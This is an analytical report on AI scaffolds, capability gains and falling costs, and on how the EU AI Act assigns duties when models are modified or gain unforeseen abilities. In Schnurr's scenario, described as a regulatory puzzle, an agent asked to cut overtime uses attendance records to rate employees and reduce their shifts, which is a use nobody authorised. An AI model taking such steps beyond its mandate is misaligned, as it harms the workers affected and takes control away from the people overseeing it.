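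The 28-point figure is less reliable than it looks. It excludes attempts spoiled by a software fault, and the gap is 14 points if those count as failures. ReAct did worst with Opus on the harder questions, but it also had a different web tool from the other two scaffolds, so some of the difference may be due to the tool. Starace, who worked alone, also turned off the models' extended reasoning to save money. The study is still a good reason not to assume that scaffolds stop mattering as models improve.

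### Is the base model still the main constraint?

Goemans and colleagues discuss an objection to their argument, which is that scaffolds and extra inference can only do what the underlying model allows. The best-known demonstrations, including Big Sleep, used models at or near the frontier. If the objection is right, regulators could focus on a few powerful models and worry less about what people build around them.

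The gains from tools and extra inference compute depend on the model. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained almost nothing from the same tools that greatly improved GPT-4 Turbo's performance. Goemans and colleagues themselves say that longer reasoning did little for earlier models, and that newer models benefit from it because reinforcement learning taught them to use it. Starace also cites Ndzomga's (2026) comparison of 33 scaffolds, in which the scaffold made absolute scores hard to predict but left the ranking stable.

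New models are also improving faster than scaffolds have been shown to. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update from November, reports that time horizons on mostly software tasks are doubling about every 3.6 months. Public models now reach up to 27 hours, compared with about one hour in March 2025. At that rate, if a scaffold doubled a model's time horizon, new models would match it without the scaffold in less than four months. Hacking ability has grown more slowly, doubling every 5.7 months since 2024, according to a Lyptus Research study described in The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

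These trends do not isolate the base model, though. Developers now train models specifically to work in scaffolds and to reason for longer, so part of the improvement comes from models making better use of scaffolds and extra reasoning time. Goemans and colleagues expect basic tools to add less as models become more competent, but complex systems of agents to add more. Epoch AI's finding that weaker models benefit most from a good scaffold supports the first half of this prediction. There is less evidence for the second half, and the best is probably Starace's result for Opus.

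Their main reply to the objection is that even if the best model sets the upper limit on dangerous abilities, scaffolds and extra inference let more people get close to that limit with cheaper or older models. This seems right, and it means the two sides are partly answering different questions. A regulator worried about the most dangerous thing any AI can do should look mainly at the newest models, while one worried about how many people can do something moderately dangerous, such as breaking into a small hospital's network, has more reason to care about scaffolds.

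A gain on a benchmark may also shrink in real work. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* summarises a November 2026 test of six recent models on tasks from Epoch's staff. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's overall benchmark index, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Free copies and falling prices

A good scaffold takes skill to build. Starace notes that METR once spent two to three weeks of engineering time tuning scaffolds for just two models. But a scaffold is ordinary software, and Goemans and colleagues point out that once a method is known, it spreads freely. A company that keeps a model's weights on its own servers still can't do much about a scaffold that someone has posted online.

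People can also connect an existing scaffold to a new model. Naptime, for example, was designed to work with any model. An agent that was harmless with last year's model might become dangerous when its owner switches to this year's, even if the scaffold stays the same. The switch does not always go smoothly. Brand and Denain warn that results with one scaffold often do not carry over to another.

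The remaining cost is that of running the agent, which has fallen very quickly. *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (Roodman and Bye, 2026) estimates that the lowest price of reaching a given score on five benchmarks of mathematics, science and games fell about 13-fold a year on average. In January 2025, reaching 75% on a set of PhD-level science questions cost about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, it cost 0.04 cents. If a hacking agent's running costs fell at the average rate, a job that costs $10,000 today would cost about $770 in a year and $59 in two.

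That projection is probably too steep for older abilities. Prices fall fastest, by about 66% a quarter, just after a model first reaches a given score, and two years later they fall by about 32% a quarter. The savings also come largely from switching to newer models, so an attacker who kept using the same model would not get them.

Other measures show prices falling much more slowly. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) tracks the posted prices of more than 3,000 models. The price of the same model fell only about 10% a year. Zhu found that prices roughly halved each year after adjusting for quality, but that the cost of a completed task had stopped falling because reasoning models use so many more tokens. Earlier estimates varied just as widely. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites annual price falls of about 3-fold on one mathematics benchmark and 24-fold on another.

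The figures differ partly because Zhu's cost per task measures what customers spend as they move to models that produce longer reasoning, while Roodman and Bye's measures the lowest cost of reaching a level of performance that was already possible. The second figure is more relevant to someone who wants one particular ability and does not need the best model available. Many criminals who can't afford an agent when a model comes out may be able to afford it a year or two later.

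## Which uses does the EU AI Act cover, and can an unforeseen capability fall into a risk tier?

The AI Act's rules on uses sort AI systems into four tiers: prohibited practices, high-risk systems, systems with transparency duties, and everything else. Whether a system is high-risk depends mainly on the purpose stated by its provider, the company that develops it and places it on the market. Fine-tuning or a scaffold can therefore make a system far more capable without moving it into the high-risk tier. The list of high-risk uses also leaves out some of the most alarming abilities, such as help with cyberattacks or biological weapons.

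### The four tiers

Article 5 bans a short list of practices, including scoring people by their social behaviour, manipulating them in harmful ways, and reading employees' emotions at work (except for medical or safety reasons). According to *Chapter II*, an independent guide to the Act, there are now ten prohibitions, with fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide annual turnover. The prohibitions apply to both providers and deployers (organisations that use a system under their own authority).

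These bans can cover an unplanned ability because they apply to the use of a system as well as its sale. The European Commission's *Report adopted pursuant to Article 112(1) of Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2026) concludes that the bans on manipulation and on exploiting vulnerable people may cover AI systems intended for scams, if the financial harm is significant and the AI plausibly caused it. The bookkeeping firm never intended its agent for scams, but the employee who used it to defraud pensioners might still have broken Article 5. However, the ban would not have led anyone to test the agent for impersonation beforehand.

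High-risk systems are legal, but their providers have to manage risks, control data quality, keep technical documentation, allow for human oversight and show that they comply before selling the systems. Under Article 6, a system can be high-risk because it is part of a regulated product, such as a medical device, or because it has a use listed in Annex III.

Under the product rules (Annex I), AI is high-risk only if it is a safety component of a product or the product itself, and the law requires an outside body to check that product. The Digital Omnibus on AI (European Parliament and Council, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, 2026) narrowed the definition of a safety component. AI that only adds convenience or improves performance no longer counts, unless its failure would endanger health and safety. That exception could cover some unplanned effects. For example, an agent that a manufacturer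 adds to a medical device purely for convenience could still be a safety component if a malfunction would endanger patients.

Article 50 imposes transparency duties so that people know when they are dealing with an AI, or looking at a deepfake or other synthetic content. The Watcher Post's *AI Act, al via le linee guida sulla trasparenza* (2026) reports that the Commission published guidelines on these duties in July 2026, shortly before they began to apply on 2 August. A scaffold can bring a system into this tier. Once the bookkeeping firm's software could email customers and answer their replies, the firm would probably have had to make sure they knew they were writing to a machine, though a fraudster would presumably remove any notice saying so.

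Everything else is in a tier that European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025) labels "minimal-to-no risk" and describes as unregulated, but a few duties still apply. Providers and deployers of any AI system have to help their staff understand AI, and general-purpose models have separate duties that depend on the model's capabilities.

### What Annex III lists

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), published on 19 May 2026, describe the list in Annex III as exhaustive. It covers eight areas, and only certain uses within each area are high-risk:

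| Area | Examples of listed uses |
|---|---|
| Biometrics | Identifying people at a distance, recognising emotions |
| Critical infrastructure | Safety components in road traffic, digital networks, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity |
| Education and vocational training | Deciding admissions, marking work, detecting cheating |
| Employment | Recruiting, managing and monitoring workers |
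| Essential private and public services | Deciding on benefits, scoring credit, pricing life and health insurance, sorting emergency calls |
| Law enforcement | Assessing evidence, predicting reoffending, profiling suspects |
| Migration, asylum and border control | Assessing the risk a traveller poses, examining asylum and visa applications |
| Justice and democratic processes | Assisting judges, influencing elections |

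A system for planning cyberattacks or making biological weapons fits none of these entries. The entries on critical infrastructure come closest, but they cover safety components, such as AI that helps keep a water supply running safely. An agent that could shut down that water supply from outside is not a safety component.

Loss of control over an agent isn't on the list either, and would be hard to add because it is a failure of a system rather than a use for it. A hiring agent that ignored its operator's instructions would be high-risk because it is used for hiring, but a coding agent that did the same would not be. The Act deals with such dangers mainly through its duties on the most capable general-purpose models.

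### Purpose and foreseeable misuse

Article 3(12) defines a system's intended purpose as the use the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales materials, public statements and technical documents. "Reasonably foreseeable misuse", defined in Article 3(13), falls outside the intended purpose. For almost every entry in Annex III, a system can be high-risk only if its intended purpose includes the listed use. The provider judges this itself before the system goes on sale, under the supervision of national authorities.

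Suppose a company sells an AI agent for booking business travel, and a customer discovers that it can also rate employees' performance. The discovery doesn't make the agent high-risk, but the agent becomes high-risk if the company starts advertising it as a way to manage staff, even if the software hasn't changed. Foreseeable misuse becomes relevant only once a system is high-risk, when the provider has to consider it when managing risks.

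Fine-tuning and scaffolds are more likely to matter when a system already works in a listed area. Article 6(3) exempts a listed system if it meets any one of these conditions:

- it performs a narrow procedural task
- it improves the result of work that a person has already finished
- it looks for patterns in past decisions without replacing or influencing them, unless a person properly reviews the result
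- it does preparatory work for an assessment

None of these exemptions applies if the system profiles people. The Commission's example of a narrow procedural task is software that sorts school applications by the grade applied for. If the provider fine-tuned the software to score applicants too, it would lose the exemption because it would be evaluating them, so a new ability can move a product into the high-risk tier. But the provider decides for itself whether an exemption applies, though it must document its reasoning and register the system.

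### Products that can do almost anything

A general-purpose assistant is harder to classify than admissions software because many employers will use it to sort job applications even if its provider never mentions hiring.

The European Commission addresses this problem in paragraph 12 of its draft guidelines. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and doesn't consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will count high-risk uses as part of the intended purpose. This applies especially when those uses are feasible and reasonably foreseeable given what the system can do. Forbidding high-risk uses in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or advertising promote them. The provider has to describe the limits clearly, concretely and consistently across all its materials.

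Under paragraph 12, capability can therefore affect classification. For example, the provider of a general assistant might add a scaffold that lets it open hundreds of attachments and fill in a spreadsheet. The assistant could then sort CVs in bulk, and it isn't hard to foresee that employers will try this. If the provider continues to market the assistant for all kinds of office work, it may well be high-risk, even if nobody at the company has thought about hiring.

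Providers can easily avoid the high-risk tier by consistently excluding high-risk uses. An employer who sorted CVs with the assistant anyway would then be using it outside its intended purpose, and might take on the provider's duties under Article 25. Paragraph 12 therefore gives companies more reason to write careful product descriptions than to test what their products can do.

Some lawyers argue instead that the user defines the purpose of a general-purpose system by choosing what to do with it, so an assistant has no high-risk purpose until an employer gives it one. Article 25 of the Act offers them some support. It applies, among others, to people who make a general-purpose system high-risk by changing its purpose, which implies that such a system need not be high-risk from the start.

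But Article 3(12) refers to the use intended by the provider, and under paragraph 12 a general-purpose system would still start outside the high-risk tier if its provider had properly excluded high-risk uses. The Commission's reading seems better, though it is not binding, and only the Court of Justice of the European Union can settle the matter.

The dispute is about who has to comply when someone puts a general-purpose system to a listed use, so it makes no difference to abilities outside the list. Under either reading, the ability to break into company networks does not make an agent high-risk. The agent might be high-risk because it can also sort CVs, and its provider would then have to consider foreseeable misuse. That duty probably would not lead the provider to test for hacking, since hacking is unrelated to the reason the system was high-risk.

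The guidelines were also still a draft in early December 2026. Article 6(5), which the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces, set a deadline of 2 February 2026, and even the draft was more than three months late. Secure Privacy, a compliance company, reports that the consultation ran until 23 July and that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year.

### Several agents, one system

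A company might try to stay out of the high-risk tier by dividing a task among several agents. In recruitment, one agent could extract details from CVs, another could compare them with the job description, and a third could draft interview invitations. Each might seem to be doing minor preparatory work.

The draft guidelines close this gap. If the agents' combined purpose or joint outputs materially influence a decision about an individual, the European Commission treats them as one system, and the exemptions for minor tasks do not apply. Functions separate from the decision are excluded. This is a sensible rule for scaffolds that divide work among agents.

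However, it covers linked agents only if together they serve an intended high-risk purpose. If a group of coding agents turned out to be unexpectedly good at breaking into other companies' systems, treating them as one system would not make that system high-risk. The Digital Omnibus names agentic AI in a new list of technology codes, but the codes only record which kinds of system an assessment body is competent to examine.

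### When the high-risk rules begin

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. The Digital Omnibus postponed them from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 for the uses in Annex III, and from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028 for the products in Annex I.

The European Parliament and Council said the delay was mainly because many national authorities were not ready, and neither were the technical standards that tell companies how to comply. According to European Parliament Research, the European standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and by October 2026 had published only one of the standards, on quality management.

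If a system is already on the market when the high-risk requirements begin to apply, it will have to meet them only if its design changes significantly after that date. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case. A company that starts selling a hiring agent in November 2027 could keep selling the same design for years without meeting the requirements. A new scaffold or another round of fine-tuning could trigger them if it counts as a significant design change.

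### How the list can grow

Article 7 lets the Commission add uses to Annex III without a new law, through a delegated act that it adopts itself under powers given in existing legislation. The delegated act takes effect unless the Parliament or the Council objects within three months, or six if either asks for more time.

The Commission can add a use only if it falls within one of the eight existing areas and poses a risk at least as great as that of the uses already on the list. It could probably add another use of AI in hiring or insurance, but it could not add help with biological weapons, because that belongs to none of the eight areas. Adding a new area would take legislation. The Commission must review the areas by 2 August 2028 and every four years after that, according to the European Commission's *Article 112* page.

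It is also unclear when the Commission can start using the power. Article 7 is in Section 1 of the high-risk chapter, according to the contents list on artificialintelligenceact.eu, and the Omnibus postponed that section to December 2027 for Annex III systems. But the Act grants the power for five years from August 2024, which suggests that the Commission already has it.

Under Article 112, the Commission must also consider once a year whether to change the uses in Annex III or the prohibitions in Article 5. The first review, dated 20 May 2026, drew on a public consultation with 547 responses and on 3,791 incidents from January 2024 to May 2025, mostly taken from media reports. The newest incidents were already a year old, and all happened before Moonshot released Kimi K2.5.

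Many member states told the European Commission that it was too early to change the Annex III list, which had not yet begun to apply. About 20% of respondents to the consultation wanted additions. Some proposed AI for debt collection, an addition that might one day make the bookkeeping firm's payment reminders high-risk. Others worried about chatbots that offer emotional support. The Commission accepted that most self-help chatbots fit none of the listed uses, but decided to gather more evidence before proposing anything.

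One member state suggested a ban on AI systems intended to create or spread malware. The Commission replied that other EU laws, including a 2013 directive on attacks against information systems, seemed to cover the risk well enough, and put the idea on a list for further monitoring. The review contains nothing on biological weapons or on agents escaping human control.

This way of gathering evidence is poorly suited to new capabilities. The Commission set aside incidents that involved only hypothetical risks, and looked closely only at damage that had happened or was reasonably likely. This approach could easily exclude a dangerous capability that researchers find in a laboratory before anyone has misused it. Article 7 does not require such a narrow approach, since its criteria for adding a use include potential harm as well as harm already done.

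### The ban on nudification apps

Only new legislation can change the prohibitions in Article 5. This has happened once so far, with a ban on AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The best-known examples are "nudification" apps, which turn ordinary photographs of people into fake nudes.

An app called DeepNude was producing fake nude images of women in 2019, two years before the Commission proposed the AI Act, but the Act's original prohibitions did not cover this capability. The annual review found sexual deepfakes, some of them depicting minors, among the incidents of 2024 and 2025. The Commission concluded that the existing bans on manipulation and exploitation did not apply, because they concern systems that push people into harmful behaviour, and a person can be the victim of a fake nude without doing anything.

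| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| 2019 | DeepNude appears |
| 2021 | The Commission proposes the AI Act |
| August 2024 | The Act enters into force without a ban on such tools |
| January 2024 to May 2025 | Sexual deepfakes feature in the incidents that the Commission later reviews |
| June and July 2025 | Several respondents raise nude deepfakes in the Commission's consultation |
| November 2025 | The Commission proposes the Digital Omnibus |
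| July 2026 | The Parliament and the Council sign the Omnibus, including the ban |
| 2 December 2026 | The ban begins to apply |

The ban took effect just over a year after the Commission proposed the Omnibus, nearly three years after the start of the period covered by the incident review, and more than seven years after DeepNude. The victims were easy to identify, the harm needed no technical explanation, and lawmakers could attach the ban to a bill already in progress. These conditions were favourable, so a law against a less visible danger might well take longer.

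It is hard to tell how many of these tools relied on models that third parties had modified, because the incident databases contained only brief summaries. These often gave too little detail even to decide how the Act would classify a case. The example is therefore better evidence about how fast the law can change than about fine-tuning. The capability was also not strictly unforeseen, since lawmakers could have known about it when they wrote the original Act.

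The wording of the ban is more relevant to modified models, because it goes beyond intended purpose. A provider breaks the law if it sells a system intended to make such images. It also breaks the law if two other conditions hold together:

1. The system's design, training, capabilities or features make such images a reasonably foreseeable and reproducible result, without "significant technical modification".
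2. The system lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards to prevent those images reliably, taking foreseeable misuse into account, and to correct misuse that people observe or report.

A general image generator with weak filters can therefore be illegal even if its provider never wanted anyone to make sexual images with it. The European Parliament and Council kept a purpose test for deployers, who break the ban only if they use a system in order to make the prohibited material.

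The ban thus makes a provider responsible for a harmful ability it did not intend, but only for a narrow group of outputs that lawmakers had already identified. The same test does not apply to agents that can hack or impersonate people, and extending it to them would require amending the Act again.

The original provider's responsibility will also depend heavily on what counts as a significant technical modification, which the Omnibus does not define. If courts treat the brief fine-tuning that removes a model's safeguards as minor, companies that publish a model's weights inside a finished image generator will have to plan for such fine-tuning. If courts treat any change to the weights as significant, the original provider will usually not be responsible once someone has fine-tuned the model.

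The recitals to the Omnibus suggest safeguards such as data cleaning, refusal training, content filters and ways to report abuse. They also say that what a provider can reasonably do to correct misuse depends on how it released the system, giving open-source releases as an example. For a model with published weights, cleaning the training data before release is probably the most durable of these safeguards, though further training could undo its effect.

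## When does changing an AI system make someone responsible for it under EU law?

Someone who changes another company's AI system can take on the legal duties of its provider, but only if the changed system is high-risk. An employer that uses an ordinary office assistant to rank job applicants may become a provider without modifying the software, but a programmer who turns the same assistant into a skilled hacking agent may take on no high-risk duties.

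### Three ways to become a provider

The rule is in Article 25(1) of the AI Act, which the European Commission's *Article 25* page gives as amended in July 2026. A distributor, importer, deployer or other third party becomes the provider of a high-risk system by doing any of these things:

- putting its own name or trademark on a high-risk system that is already on the market
- making a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system that remains high-risk afterwards
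- changing the intended purpose of a system that was not high-risk, including a general-purpose system, so that it becomes high-risk

A firm that sells another company's hiring software under its own label becomes the provider even if it doesn't change the software, but the two companies can divide the duties differently by contract. A company that modifies its own product is already the provider, so Article 25 isn't needed to make it responsible.

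Article 25 does not apply yet, because the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) postponed it along with the other high-risk duties.

### What counts as a substantial modification

Before a high-risk system goes on sale, its provider must carry out a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The definition of a substantial modification in Article 3(23) depends on that first assessment. A later change is substantial if two conditions hold:

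1. The provider did not foresee or plan the change in the first assessment.
2. The change affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements, or alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed it.

The definition covers unforeseen changes to a system, not unforeseen capabilities. If a customer discovers that a hiring agent has an alarming capability, but nobody has changed the agent since its assessment, the discovery does not count as a modification.

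*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (Schnurr, 2026) traces the idea of substantial modification to EU product-safety law. The Blue Guide, the Commission's handbook on product rules, treats a modified product as new if its performance, purpose or type has changed in a way the original risk assessment did not foresee, the change has created a different hazard or a higher risk, and someone then supplies the product or puts it into service. A factory that refits a metal press to run at twice the speed would be a typical case. The AI Act keeps the comparison with the original assessment but has no separate test for higher risk. A change that makes an AI system more dangerous counts as a substantial modification only if it affects the system's compliance with the requirements for high-risk systems or changes its intended purpose.

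The European Commission's *Recital 128* page gives a new operating system or software architecture as examples of changes that may affect compliance. The modified system should then count as new and be assessed again. According to the European Commission's *Article 43* page, this applies even if nobody sells the system on and the current deployer keeps using it.

A new assessment places a limited burden on the provider. For every area of Annex III except biometrics, the provider carries it out without an outside body. The Blue Guide also says that companies need not repeat tests on aspects that the modification did not affect.

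Article 43(4) makes an exception for systems that continue to learn after they go on sale. Changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them at the first assessment and recorded them in the technical documentation. For example, the provider of a credit-scoring system could document that the system will update itself every month on new repayment data, and set limits on how much its accuracy may change. An update within those limits would not need a new assessment.

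Schnurr points out that this gives providers a strategic choice about how many possible changes to describe in the first assessment. Describing more changes leaves the provider and its customers more room to make them later, but it also makes the first assessment harder, since the provider has to show that the system would still comply after all of them.

### From routine update to new system

Schnurr's main example is a retailer that buys a system for ranking applicants for entry-level shop jobs. Its HR department later feeds in performance reviews and attendance records so that the system can also judge existing staff for promotion. The department also adds a feature that analyses candidates' video recordings. If these changes were not foreseen in the first assessment, they are likely to be a substantial modification, which would make the retailer the provider.

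Schnurr finds smaller changes much harder to classify:

- The retailer uses the unchanged system for all its vacancies, not just entry-level ones.
- It regularly retrains the system on the past year's applications, which may slightly change how the system performs for different demographic groups.
- It lowers the cut-off for the shortlist, using settings that the vendor provides.
- The vendor replaces the underlying general-purpose model with a newer version, which significantly changes the system's accuracy.

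Replacing the model is probably the most important of these changes for unexpected capabilities, because a new model can add many abilities at once. Whether the replacement counts as a substantial modification may depend on what the vendor wrote in its first assessment.

Schnurr wants the Commission to publish criteria and examples. His list of changes that might affect compliance includes fine-tuning on different data, adding tools or an agent scaffold, rewriting standing instructions in a way that unlocks new capabilities, and changing safety filters or human oversight. If the Commission adopted this list, most techniques that make a released model more capable would at least raise the question of whether a high-risk system needs a new assessment.

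He also argues that routine updates should normally stay outside the rule, so that companies are not afraid to improve their products. Because many small updates can add up to a large unassessed change, he suggests regulators could require a periodic review of their combined effect, though he warns that this would add to companies' costs.

Schnurr wrote the paper for the Centre on Regulation in Europe (CERRE), a Brussels think tank whose members include technology companies, regulators and universities. Several members, including Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft, supported or gave input to the series the paper belongs to, although CERRE says they are not responsible for the contents. A narrow reading of "substantial modification" would save such companies money, so his advice on routine updates deserves more caution than his account of what the law leaves unclear.

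In December 2025, the European Commission promised guidance, as MLex's *Multiple AI Act guidelines to be developed in 2026, EU Commission says* (2025) reports. The Commission's statement, *Supporting the implementation of the AI Act with clear guidelines*, lists separate guidelines for 2026 on substantial modification and on responsibilities along the value chain (the companies that supply, adapt and use a system). Its draft classification guidelines of May 2026 described the value-chain guidelines as still in preparation. Neither set seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

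Even good guidelines might not help when a system's behaviour changes because of something outside it. Schnurr describes a hospital where one AI system rates each patient's surgical risk, and another uses the rating to decide how readily to raise an alarm on the ward after surgery. The first provider recalibrates its system on newer patients, under a plan it declared in advance, and the ratings become more accurate for elderly people. But the alarm system was validated on ratings with a different scale, so it may now miss patients who are deteriorating. Nobody has modified the alarm system, and the update to the risk ratings was probably not substantial, so neither provider would have to do a new assessment.

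### Capability against purpose

Most AI systems are not high-risk, so the rule on substantial modification does not apply to them. For these systems, responsibility under Article 25 depends only on purpose. The table shows how the high-risk rules apply when someone changes one.

| | The system stays outside the listed uses | The system moves into a listed use |
|---|---|---|
| **Its capabilities barely change** | No new duties. A shop rewords its payment reminders. | Provider duties. The shop starts using the same software to decide which private customers are creditworthy. |
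| **Its capabilities increase greatly** | No new duties. The bookkeeping firm adds an email tool, and its software becomes able to impersonate people. | Provider duties. A company gives an office assistant tools for sorting thousands of CVs and sells it for recruitment. |

The shop that starts using the software to judge customers' credit takes on risk management, documentation and the other duties of a provider without changing the software, while the bookkeeping firm takes on none of these duties despite creating a much more dangerous product.

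The firm may still have transparency duties. The result could differ for a general-purpose assistant whose provider has not excluded high-risk uses. Under the Commission's draft guidelines, a large gain in capability could make such an assistant high-risk, but only because of listed uses such as hiring.

If a system is already high-risk, a gain in capability can have legal consequences even if the system's purpose stays the same. Suppose a vendor gives its hiring agent access to a command line so that it can handle unusual file formats. This could affect the agent's compliance with the cybersecurity and human oversight requirements, so the vendor might well have to assess it again. If the vendor gave the same tool to a coding agent, the high-risk rules would require nothing, even though the coding agent would probably be better at misusing it.

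One reason for this arrangement is that almost every software update adds some capability, so a rule requiring an assessment for each one would cover an enormous number of harmless products. A change of purpose is also easier for a company to recognise, because someone has usually decided to make it.

### When nobody chose the purpose

That reasoning is weaker for general-purpose assistants, which can end up in a high-risk use without anyone clearly deciding to use them that way. Schnurr works through several versions of a case in which a company licenses a chat assistant that its provider did not put on the market as high-risk.

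In the simplest version, the company builds a recruiting tool on the assistant. The tool sends the assistant a job description and a batch of CVs with a carefully written prompt, and gets back a ranked shortlist with reasons. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system under Article 25(1)(c), the rule on changes of purpose, because it has chosen to use the assistant for recruitment, which Annex III lists. The prompt and the connecting software do not trigger the rule. The company is a provider even if it never sells the tool, because putting a system into service for one's own use also counts.

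In another version, the company gives the assistant to all its staff for general office work. HR staff still screen and rank applicants themselves, but they use the assistant to summarise CVs, and some have it compare candidates' skills, experience and degrees. Schnurr finds it unclear whether this is close enough to recruitment to make the company a provider. He has the same doubt about university teachers who use an assistant to write exam questions and model answers, then mark students' work by hand.

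Schnurr worries that a low threshold would turn very many ordinary users into providers of high-risk systems. That concern seems right, since few employers could document and test an assistant they had only licensed. But if a high threshold meant that a company became a provider only by formally adopting the assistant for recruitment, the company would have a reason not to find out how its HR staff use it. Using it to summarise a CV may well be harmless preparation, but using it to compare candidates systematically can easily decide who gets an interview.

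In the last version, the provider adds tools, planning and reasoning to the assistant, and the company connects it to internal systems. The assistant can now carry out long tasks with little supervision, and it may start contributing to a high-risk purpose that nobody deployed it for. For example, a manager might ask the agent to reduce spending on overtime. The agent finds the attendance records, works out which employees are least reliable, and gives them fewer shifts. It is now monitoring and managing workers, which is a listed use, even though the manager only wanted to lower costs.

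Schnurr considers Article 25(1)(c) ill-suited to this case because it applies to someone who modifies a system's intended purpose. The provider has not changed its description of the product, and the company has not decided to use the agent for managing staff. The high-risk purpose arises from the agent's own choice of steps, and an agent cannot be a provider. The assistant was also never high-risk, so there is no earlier assessment to compare its behaviour with.

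Either the provider or the employer could be responsible. The provider added the features that let the agent act alone, and if it marketed the agent for all kinds of work without excluding high-risk uses, the draft guidelines would probably make it responsible from the start. If the provider did exclude them, the employer is the more natural candidate, because it connected the agent to the attendance records and could have restricted its access. But telling customers in writing not to use the agent for high-risk work does not by itself stop the agent from doing it. Schnurr leaves the allocation of responsibility to future guidance.

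### Agents that drift within a high-risk use

A related problem affects agents whose purpose is high-risk from the start. Their behaviour can drift, changing gradually while they run, without anyone retraining or reconfiguring them. For instance, an agent may save notes from earlier tasks and adjust its plans according to what worked.

*AI Agents under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith et al., 2026) concludes that high-risk agents whose behaviour drifts in ways that cannot be traced cannot currently satisfy the Act's essential requirements. On this view, a new assessment would not be enough to make such an agent lawful, because the provider could not show that it complied.

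Under the exception in Article 43(4), a provider can allow for changes in a system that keeps learning, but only if it determines them in advance and documents them. Suppose a hiring agent takes notes on which shortlisted candidates managers choose to interview, and after six months it ranks applicants from certain towns lower. If the provider can trace the change to particular notes, it can check whether the change falls within the documented limits and delete the notes if it doesn't. If the provider can't trace the cause, it will struggle to say whether the agent still meets the requirements or whether the change is a substantial modification.

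The conclusion applies only to high-risk agents whose drift the provider cannot trace, so detailed logs, limits on memory and regular resets might be enough to keep many products lawful. It is also a judgement about early 2026, when most of the technical standards that Nannini and colleagues examined were still working drafts.

Nannini and colleagues dismiss as science fiction a system that changes its own goals or intended field of use without outside control. In Schnurr's example, the agent that cuts overtime keeps the goal the manager gave it and manages staff as a step towards that goal, so the example does not depend on such a system. Nannini and colleagues recommend that a provider begin with a full inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and the people it affects. In Schnurr's example, an inventory that included the attendance records and the shift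 schedule would have given the company an early warning.

### What the original provider still owes

When someone else becomes the provider under Article 25, the original provider stops being the provider of that particular system. It must still cooperate closely with the new one. The Digital Omnibus made this duty more specific by listing what cooperation includes, where relevant:

- technical documentation sufficient to assess compliance
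- information about known limitations and failure modes
- targeted technical access, including for testing and validation

These provisions could help downstream developers. They answer part of Schnurr's complaint, made before the amendment became law, that the Act did not specify what documents and access a new provider could expect. But the duty covers only known failure modes, so an original provider that has never tested its assistant with tools has nothing to disclose about how the assistant behaves with them. The original provider can also still protect its trade secrets.

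The original provider has no duty to cooperate if it has clearly specified that nobody may change its system into a high-risk one. The same kind of statement that can keep a general assistant out of the high-risk tier may also free its provider from helping anyone who uses the assistant for a high-risk purpose. The company that built the recruiting tool would then have to prove compliance without the original provider's documentation. This may deter some companies from building such tools, but those that go ahead will know less about the risks. Schnurr notes that it is unclear what form the statement must take, or whether the provider must support it with technical safeguards.

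A separate duty in Article 25(4) may partly fill this gap. Anyone who supplies a system, model, tool or component for a high-risk system must agree in writing with that system's provider on the information, technical access and other help needed for compliance. This duty has no exemption for suppliers that have ruled out high-risk use, so Schnurr finds it unclear whether they would still have to help.

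The duty is hard to apply to models with published weights. Article 25(4) exempts free and open-source tools and components, but not general-purpose models. Read literally, it would require Moonshot to make an agreement with every company that builds a high-risk system on Kimi K2.5, including companies it has never heard of. CERRE's *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) warns that the provider of a high-risk system may also be unable to identify all its upstream suppliers, let alone sign contracts with them. CERRE would prefer information to pass through existing contracts. That might work for Cursor, which had a commercial partnership covering its use of Kimi, but not for someone who only downloaded the weights.

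Information is even less likely to reach the original provider. Schnurr finds no rule that directly requires a company to tell the original provider when it modifies a system. High-risk systems must appear in an EU database, but a provider would have to search it for products built on its own system. It is also unclear whether providers must monitor how customers use their systems, and Schnurr thinks full monitoring may be impossible for a provider that serves many customers through an API. A company that added tools to an assistant and discovered a dangerous new ability could therefore fix its own product without telling the assistant's provider, whose other customers might be adding the same tools.

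## When do the EU's general-purpose model rules reach someone who modifies a model?

The AI Act also has rules for general-purpose AI models that apply regardless of how the models are used. In principle, these rules could cover the hacking agents and accidental impersonators that the high-risk rules miss. But someone who modifies another company's model usually comes under them only if the modification takes more than a third of the compute used to train the original. Ordinary fine-tuning uses thousands of times less than that, and building a scaffold uses no training compute. However, Cursor seems to have passed that threshold with the coding models it built on Kimi K2.5.

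### Why models have their own rules

A general-purpose model can be built into many different products. To meet their own legal duties, the companies that build those products rely on the model's developer for the information they need about it. According to the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025), this gives developers a particular responsibility. Chapter V of the Act therefore places duties on them directly, with extra duties for the most advanced models.

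Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose model as one that shows significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks, and can be built into many kinds of system. This is hard to check, so the Commission's guidelines use training compute as a guide. A model probably qualifies if it can generate language, or turn text into images or video, and its training took more than 10²³ FLOP (arithmetic operations), which is roughly what it takes to train a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data. Epoch AI had identified at least 201 such models and another 126 possible ones when the guidelines came out, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*.

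The compute threshold has exceptions. A model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train does not count as general-purpose if all it does well is transcribe speech, and an unusually versatile model counts even if it falls below the threshold.

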